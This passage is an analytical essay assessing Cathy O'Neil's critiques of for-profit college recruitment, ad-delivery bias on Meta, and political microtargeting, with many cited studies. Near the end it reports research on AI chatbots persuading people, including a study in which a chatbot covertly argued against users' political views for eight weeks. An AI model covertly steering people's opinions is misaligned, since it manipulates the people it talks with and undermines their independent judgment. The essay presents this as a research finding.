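Callbacks are a limited measure, because some employers hardly look at where an applicant studied. *Understanding employers' responses to for-profit colleges* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes another experiment, in which employers filling clerical jobs were just as likely to contact applicants whose college did not exist as applicants from real colleges. The college seems to matter more for bachelor's degrees. In *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016) found that applicants with a business degree from an online for-profit college were 22 percent less likely to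 get a callback than those from a non-selective public college.

The best evidence for O'Neil comes from students' earnings. In Brookings' *Gainfully employed?*, Cellini and Turner used tax records covering more than 800,000 students on certificate programs, most of which last no more than a year or two. They matched for-profit students with public college students of similar age, background and previous earnings. Afterward, the for-profit students were slightly less likely to have a job, those with jobs earned about 11 percent less, and the group owed about $5,000 more. Compared with similar people who never went to college, the for-profit students gained at most about $365 a year in earnings, not enough to cover their debt. The matching can't rule out hidden differences between the groups, but O'Neil appears to have been right about the harm, even though she overstated the experiment.

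### Models, salespeople and loan rules

It is less clear how much of this harm comes from the models. O'Neil herself says that by the time a recruiter is on the phone, "we've left the world of numbers behind," and some of the worst conduct in the chapter involves salespeople following instructions. A manual at Vatterott, a chain of career colleges, told recruiters to look for "Welfare Mom w/Kids," pregnant women, and people who had recently been divorced, bereaved or jailed. California's attorney general accused Corinthian of targeting "isolated" people with "low self esteem," and of lying about how many graduates found jobs.

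The University of Phoenix's parent company spent more than $1 billion on marketing in 2010. That was $2,225 per student, compared with $892 each on teaching. O'Neil says Phoenix spent more than $50 million on Google ads, which would be about a twentieth of a budget that size. The for-profit colleges in the Senate's study employed one recruiter for every 48 students.

Newswise's *For-profit colleges increase student debt regardless of background* describes a study comparing cities that went through similar economic downturns between 2000 and 2018. People were much more likely to choose a for-profit college in cities that had more of them, and attending one left them with more debt.

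O'Neil doesn't estimate how many students would have enrolled without targeted ads. The models probably made recruits cheaper to find, which helped the colleges grow. But the loan rules had already made those recruits profitable, and colleges would use the same software to find different people if they were paid for different results.

The government has mostly acted on deception and debt. In 2019 the University of Phoenix agreed to a $191 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of falsely suggesting in its ads that it worked with companies such as Microsoft to create jobs for its students. Corinthian went bankrupt in 2015, after the government put a hold on its access to student aid. O'Neil predicted that taxpayers would never recover most of its students' loans, and in 2022 the Department of Education canceled $5.8 billion owed by 560,000 of those students.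 The industry has also shrunk since O'Neil wrote, with its share of students falling from 11 to 8 percent by the time of Cellini and Turner's study.

A new federal rule comes closer to changing what colleges are paid for. Congress required an earnings test in 2025, and the U.S. Department of Education issued the final rule in mid-2026. An undergraduate program fails if its typical graduate earns less than the typical high school graduate aged 25 to 34 in the same state. Students in a program that fails in two years out of three can no longer get federal Direct Loans, according to CC Daily's *ED releases final accountability rule* (2026). NAICU's *Final Program-Level Accountability Regulations Released* (2026) adds that colleges with too many students in failing programs can lose all federal student aid, and that the rule takes full effect in July 2027.

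The test will probably affect few students. Before the final rule came out, PEER Center's *How Do College Programs Measure Up* estimated that low-earning programs enrolled fewer than four in 100 students. Just over half of those students were in undergraduate certificate programs, and 85 percent of that group attended for-profit colleges. The law left certificates out of the test, so the department made a significant change by including them. TICAS's *Department of Education’s Final Regulation Weakens Minimum Earnings Standard* (2026) nonetheless argues that the department weakened the rule.

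The rule also replaces an older test that compared graduates' debts with their earnings, according to the Federal Register's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026). Corinthian charged $68,800 for an online paralegal degree that O'Neil says cost less than $10,000 at many traditional colleges. Under the new test, such a program passes if its graduates earn slightly more than the benchmark, however much they borrowed.

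### Who decides who sees an ad

O'Neil mostly describes how colleges choose their targets, but the advertising platform also helps determine who sees an ad. Gilman (2021), in *Proliferating Predation*, divides the process into three steps. First, the advertiser works out what kind of person is likely to buy. It then sets an audience on the platform, such as people in certain zip codes. Finally, the platform selects which members of that audience see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. Because of this last step, the ad may reach a racially unbalanced group even if the college chose a balanced audience.

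In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether this happens on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and weren't very selective. For each pair, they ran two similar ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same audience, which had equal numbers of Black and white people.

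Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences in which all the Black members lived in one group of regions and all the white members in another. For example, a viewer in Raleigh would be Black and a viewer in Charlotte would be white. They then swapped the regions and repeated the test, so that location could not explain the result.

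Their measure was a simple difference:

D = s_f − s_p

Here s_f is the share of the for-profit ad's viewers who were Black, and s_p is the same share for the public college's ad. If more white people were offline that day, both shares would rise and D would stay about the same. A positive D suggests Meta's system treated the two ads differently. With 1,500 viewers for each ad, a D of about three percentage points would be statistically significant by their test.

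In all six tests that used neutral ads without faces, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad did, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gap grew when the researchers used the colleges' real ads, which showed students. For Strayer University and Colorado State, it was 7 percentage points in one neutral test and 11 with the real ads. The researchers also tested three for-profit colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for an ad from one of them, DeVry University, was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's.

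These gaps are moderate, and both ads reached many people of each race. The researchers can't see inside Meta's system to find out what causes the gaps, but they suspect that the system learns from past behavior, including responses to colleges that once targeted Black students. If so, earlier targeting would keep shaping who sees the ads after the colleges had stopped, which would be a clearer case of O'Neil's harmful feedback loop than the one in her chapter.

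Meta already had a system to reduce such gaps, which it introduced for housing ads in 2023 under a settlement with the Justice Department and later extended to job and credit ads, but not to education ads. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, DC. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black people and ads for public colleges to white people.

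According to Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Meta maintains that it shows people the ads most relevant to them. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, responds by citing a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railroad dining cars. The court held that a passenger who is refused service is entitled to more than being told that people like him are served on average. O'Neil makes much the same objection to judging borrowers by the behavior of people like them.

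Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025) reports that the court refused to dismiss any of the claims on July 24, 2025. Under that decision, Meta's conduct would be illegal if the group can prove its allegations. The court does not appear to have ruled since then on whether the group has proved them.

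## Political microtargeting

Political campaigns buy ads on the same platforms as for-profit colleges. In chapter 10, O'Neil discusses two ways these platforms can influence politics. Facebook and Google can affect elections themselves through what they choose to show people. Campaigns can also use personal data for microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups of voters. O'Neil calls microtargeting a "weapon of math destruction" (WMD), but she does not go so far as to call the platforms WMDs.

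### What Facebook can do to turnout

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook encouraged nearly all its adult American users to vote. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Robert Bond, Christopher Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment. About 60 million people saw a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and photos of up to six friends who had clicked it. A randomly chosen group of about 611,000 saw the message without the photos, and another group of about 613,000 saw no message.

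About 20 percent of the people who saw friends' photos clicked the button, compared with 18 percent of those who saw the message alone. People sometimes claim to have voted when they haven't, so the researchers also checked public voting records for about 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the photos than among people who saw nothing, while the message without photos did not affect turnout.

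The researchers estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes. They attributed about 60,000 to people who saw the photos, which is cautious, since 0.39 percent of 60 million would be about 234,000. They attributed the other 280,000 to those people's close friends, whom they identified by how often two users interacted. Each close friend who received the message raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, so more than four-fifths of the total depends on a very small effect added up over a huge number of friendships.

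O'Neil reports the total correctly but confuses the clicks with the votes. She writes that a possible difference of two points "can be huge," but the real difference in the voting records was about a fifth of that. In *Facebook's Algorithm vs. Democracy*, a commentary she wrote for PBS after the 2016 election, she wrongly says the estimate assumes that the people who clicked had voted.

Still, she is right that an effect this small could decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Florida has about 6 percent of the US population, so its share of 340,000 extra votes would be roughly 20,000. If one candidate received 51.5 percent of those, they would gain 600 votes on the other. This could happen without Facebook intending it, because the people its reminders bring to the polls may lean slightly to one side.

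The effect also seems to be real. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found more voting, including among close friends (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a laboratory study from March 2026, estimates that repeated reminders from a big platform could bring out two to three million more voters. But it measured how likely people said they were to vote, so the Facebook experiments are better evidence.

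O'Neil also describes an experiment in which Facebook showed about two million politically engaged users more hard news before the 2012 election, and the share who said they had voted rose from 64 to 67 percent. In another, two researchers asked undecided voters to read about an election using a search engine rigged to favor one party, and reported that this shifted preferences by 20 percent. O'Neil concludes that the potential for abuse is vast, but she "wouldn't yet call" Facebook's or Google's algorithms political WMDs, because she has no evidence that the companies are using them to cause harm.

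She is harsher in the PBS commentary, arguing that Facebook has unintentionally been eroding democracy by promoting whatever keeps people on the site. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested part of this idea during the 2020 election by showing some users the newest posts first instead of the ones the algorithm picked. After three months, they found no significant change in these users' polarization or political knowledge, and the users had seen more material from untrustworthy sources.

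### How the Obama campaign scored voters

O'Neil's main example of microtargeting is Barack Obama's 2012 reelection campaign. Rayid Ghani, who led its data team, had previously modeled supermarket shoppers for the consulting firm Accenture. His models could pick out shoppers who would switch brands for a small discount, so that a store didn't waste coupons on people who would pay full price. Swing voters posed a similar problem. But while a supermarket knows what its customers buy, the campaign had very little data on what might change someone's vote, so it needed proxies.

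The team began by interviewing several thousand people in depth. Some cared most about education or Social Security, and some liked Obama but rarely voted. The team then used consumer and demographic data to build a profile of each type, and searched national databases for millions more people who fitted them. The campaign sent each group its own ads and emails and A/B tested them. It found, for instance, that the subject line "Hey!" annoyed people but sometimes brought in more donations. The campaign scored each voter on their likely value as a voter, volunteer and donor, and on their views on various issues. It also identified 15 million swing voters.

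Political microtargeting uses the same reasoning from "people like you" that O'Neil objects to in e-scores. In DW's *Algorithms are 'existential threat,' says Cathy O'Neil* (2017), she explains that a campaign doesn't need to know a person's opinions if it knows the person's marketing category, because opinions within a category are fairly stable. Mistakes matter less in campaigning than in lending, because a voter in the wrong category usually just gets an irrelevant email, while a borrower may pay a higher interest rate.

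Stanton (2018), in *Is There a Difference Between Good and Bad Online Election Targeting?*, describes how the campaign also used an app to collect data on its supporters' Facebook friends. The campaign worked out which friends it might persuade and encouraged the supporters to contact them. This was legal and within Facebook's rules, but the friends had not agreed to it.

### O'Neil's objections

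O'Neil thinks microtargeting lets candidates present themselves differently to each group of voters. She illustrates this with a private fund-raiser in 2012, where the Republican candidate Mitt Romney told rich donors that 47 percent of the population lived off the government and would never vote for him. A bartender recorded the speech, and it badly damaged his campaign. She argues that microtargeting lets politicians speak this frankly to countless groups with no bartender there to record them. But Romney's speech involved no targeting software, and the chapter gives no comparable example of a candidate making contradictory promises in targeted ads.

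She also objects that voters can't see what campaigns tell their neighbors. Journalists could once follow a candidate from town to town and notice if the message changed. Creating fake online profiles to collect the ads doesn't work, she says, because campaigns match real voters to their purchases, addresses and voting records. She compares the campaigns to negotiators who meet each party separately so that the parties can't join forces.

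O'Neil also objects that campaigns ignore most people. To a campaign, a vote is worth pursuing only if the state is competitive and the voter might change their mind or stay home. In safe states this shuts out rich and poor alike, whereas most of the book's "weapons of math destruction" mainly hurt the poor. People who usually vote but miss an election get extra attention the next time, while people who never vote get hardly any. O'Neil calls this a feedback loop because she expects the neglected voters to become more disenchanted.

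O'Neil makes a bolder claim when she writes that successful microtargeting "in part, explains" false beliefs about Obama. In a 2015 survey, more than 43 percent of Republicans believed he was a Muslim, and 20 percent of Americans believed he was born abroad. O'Neil offers no evidence that people who saw targeted messages were more likely to believe either rumor. Both rumors also circulated openly, and Donald Trump promoted the one about Obama's birthplace on national television in 2011.

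After the 2012 election, the news organization ProPublica built the Message Machine, which used messages sent in by the public to work out how the Obama campaign had targeted people. O'Neil reports that different groups had heard praise for Obama from different celebrities, which she calls "no smoking gun." She still thinks the project was worthwhile because it gave people less reason for dark suspicions.

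### Cambridge Analytica

Chapter 10 includes an early account of Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that became notorious in 2018. The Guardian reported in late 2015 that the firm paid British academics to collect American voters' Facebook profiles. The firm used the profiles to rate more than 40 million voters on five personality traits, such as openness and neuroticism. Groups working with Ted Cruz's presidential campaign then designed television commercials for different types of voter. O'Neil warns that some targeting firms sell "little more than snake oil," since they are marketing to campaigns with millions of dollars to spend.

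In the PBS commentary, she repeats a Bloomberg report that the firm had used its profiles to "bombard" voters with Facebook ads for Trump. A Trump campaign official said some ads were meant to discourage white liberals, young women and African Americans from voting. O'Neil also describes how Hillary Clinton's campaign used Facebook's proxy for race to encourage Black people in Pennsylvania and Florida to vote. She later announced on MathBabe a column about Cambridge Analytica titled "Trump's 'Secret Sauce' Is Just More Ketchup."

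In 2018 it emerged that the firm had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of them friends of people who had taken a personality quiz. Stanton notes that the quiz's developer claimed to be doing academic research and broke Facebook's rules by selling the data. But people who knew the advertising business doubted that the firm could do much with it. Antonio García Martínez, who used to manage ad targeting at Facebook, told WNYC Studios in *How Facebook Helped Trump...Without Cambridge Analytica* that the people who knew least about ads were the most convinced of the firm's powers. Britain's data protection regulator closed its investigation in 2020 after finding that the firm mostly used common techniques and had probably exaggerated how much data it held.

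A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the firm had no "special sauce" but that microtargeting itself works, citing Facebook's $40 billion in annual revenue (openparliament.ca, 2018). That is weak evidence, because the revenue shows only that advertisers believe in targeting.

The reports of voter suppression look stronger than the claims about personality. In 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a database from Trump's 2016 campaign that put 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence." Trump's campaign dismissed the report. The database suggests the campaign hoped these people would stay home, but it can't show whether ads kept any of them from voting.

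### Does targeting persuade people?

In *Facebook Could Do a Lot More on Trump-Russia*, a column for Bloomberg View, O'Neil noted that nobody knew whether the ads Russians bought in 2016 had changed how Americans voted. The best test would be to show ads to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with people who didn't see them. Because the election was over, she proposed that Facebook instead look for users who had missed the ads by chance and compare their turnout with that of similar users who had seen them.

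In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report a randomized experiment they ran with Meta. For six weeks before the election, they removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users, out of about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarization. Presidential campaigns had mostly aimed their ads at their own supporters, often to ask for money. The experiment could have missed an effect small enough to matter only in a very close race.

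Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues isolated the effect of tailoring in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They tested ads on some people and used the results to predict which ad would work best on others. When all the ads were about the same policy, ads chosen this way were at least 70 percent more persuasive than those chosen by alternatives such as showing everyone the best ad overall. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested. Using more than one fact about a person added nothing, which matters for O'Neil's argument because she worries about campaigns that hold detailed files on every voter.

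Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) used the AI model GPT-4 to write political messages for 8,587 people and tailored some of them to the reader's demographics and politics. The messages changed readers' minds, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the others.

Later results have been mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person. In a study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalization added less than one percentage point to the effect of a conversation with AI. How persuasive the AI models were depended mostly on how developers had trained and instructed them, and on how many factual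 claims they made.

Secrecy doesn't seem to help much either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

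AI can be very persuasive without a file on each voter, so a law that restricts personal data would do little to limit it. But campaigns still have to get people to talk to a chatbot about politics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that generative AI had mattered much less in the 2024 elections than people predicted. The models have improved a lot since, so this finding is weak evidence about the next elections.

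### What remains if targeting persuades little

O'Neil's complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on whether the ads work. According to TechCentral, Margrethe Vestager, then an EU commissioner, asked how anyone can know what mandate an election has given if politicians made their promises in private. Political Wire quotes Alexis Madrigal as saying that his newsroom tried to track the digital campaign in 2016 and found it technically impossible to see which ads were running on Facebook.

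O'Neil asked for a public archive of ads in the DW interview. In a 2017 NZ Herald column, she wanted Facebook and Google to disclose who bought each political ad and how the buyer had targeted it. Facebook opened an archive the following year. According to Stanton, it showed who had paid for an ad and the demographics of its audience, which solved much of Madrigal's problem. But demographics don't reveal how a campaign chose its audience. Facebook later removed some sensitive targeting options, such as political leaning, religion and ethnicity. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) found that major advertisers in the 2022 midterm elections got around the removal of these options by targeting proxies for them.

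There is less reason to worry about candidates who tell each group something different, because doing so is risky and gains them little. Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner (2013) found that voters rarely prefer a message aimed at their group to a general one, and that they punish a candidate when they see a message meant for someone else. Targeting can still help people who don't need votes, such as the scammers in case studies by Open Rights Group (2025), a British campaign group.

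O'Neil's point about ignored voters holds up well, although microtargeting is not the main cause. She says in a footnote that abolishing the Electoral College would greatly reduce the problem in presidential elections, and campaigns neglected safe states long before they had detailed data. But campaigns also neglect people within competitive states, and the evidence on turnout supports her there. Ryan Enos, Anthony Fowler and Lynn Vavreck (2014) reanalyzed 24 experiments and found that efforts to get people to vote tend to widen the turnout gap between groups that vote at high rates and groups that vote at low rates. If a campaign skips people because its model predicts they won't vote, they miss encouragement that might have led them to vote.

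Since 2016 O'Neil has become more doubtful that anyone can audit the platforms. Days after the election she wrote a blog post titled *Facebook should hire me to audit their algorithm* (2016). In *Facebook’s Algorithms Are Too Big to Fix*, an October 2021 column, she says she has long thought she would never take on the job of fixing that algorithm, because it affects too many kinds of people in too many ways. She proposes that the Federal Trade Commission instead list specific harms, such as damage to trust in elections, and make Facebook hand over the data needed to test for each one. She also turned her attention to polls. She told the Los Angeles Times that polls were WMDs because people may not bother to vote if their candidate seems sure to win, and the 2017 afterword to her book is about the failure of election forecasts.

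### Europe's rules on political ads

In July 2026, in SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)*, O'Neil said that the algorithms in her book "haven't been addressed." Political ads in Europe are an exception. An EU regulation that has applied in full since October 10, 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label showing who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted it. Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data directly and consented to its use for political ads. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions.

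These rules would prevent a campaign from copying Obama's 2012 operation, which depended on consumer data that people had given to others for other purposes. O'Neil told DW in 2017 that German campaigns could avoid using names and email addresses by targeting interests that tend to go with certain political beliefs. The rules address this weakness by also requiring consent for targeting by interests if it relies on personal data.

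Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both companies complained that the rules were too broad or too hard to apply. Politicians can still post on Facebook for free, but Facebook's algorithm determines who sees those posts, and its ad archive doesn't include them.
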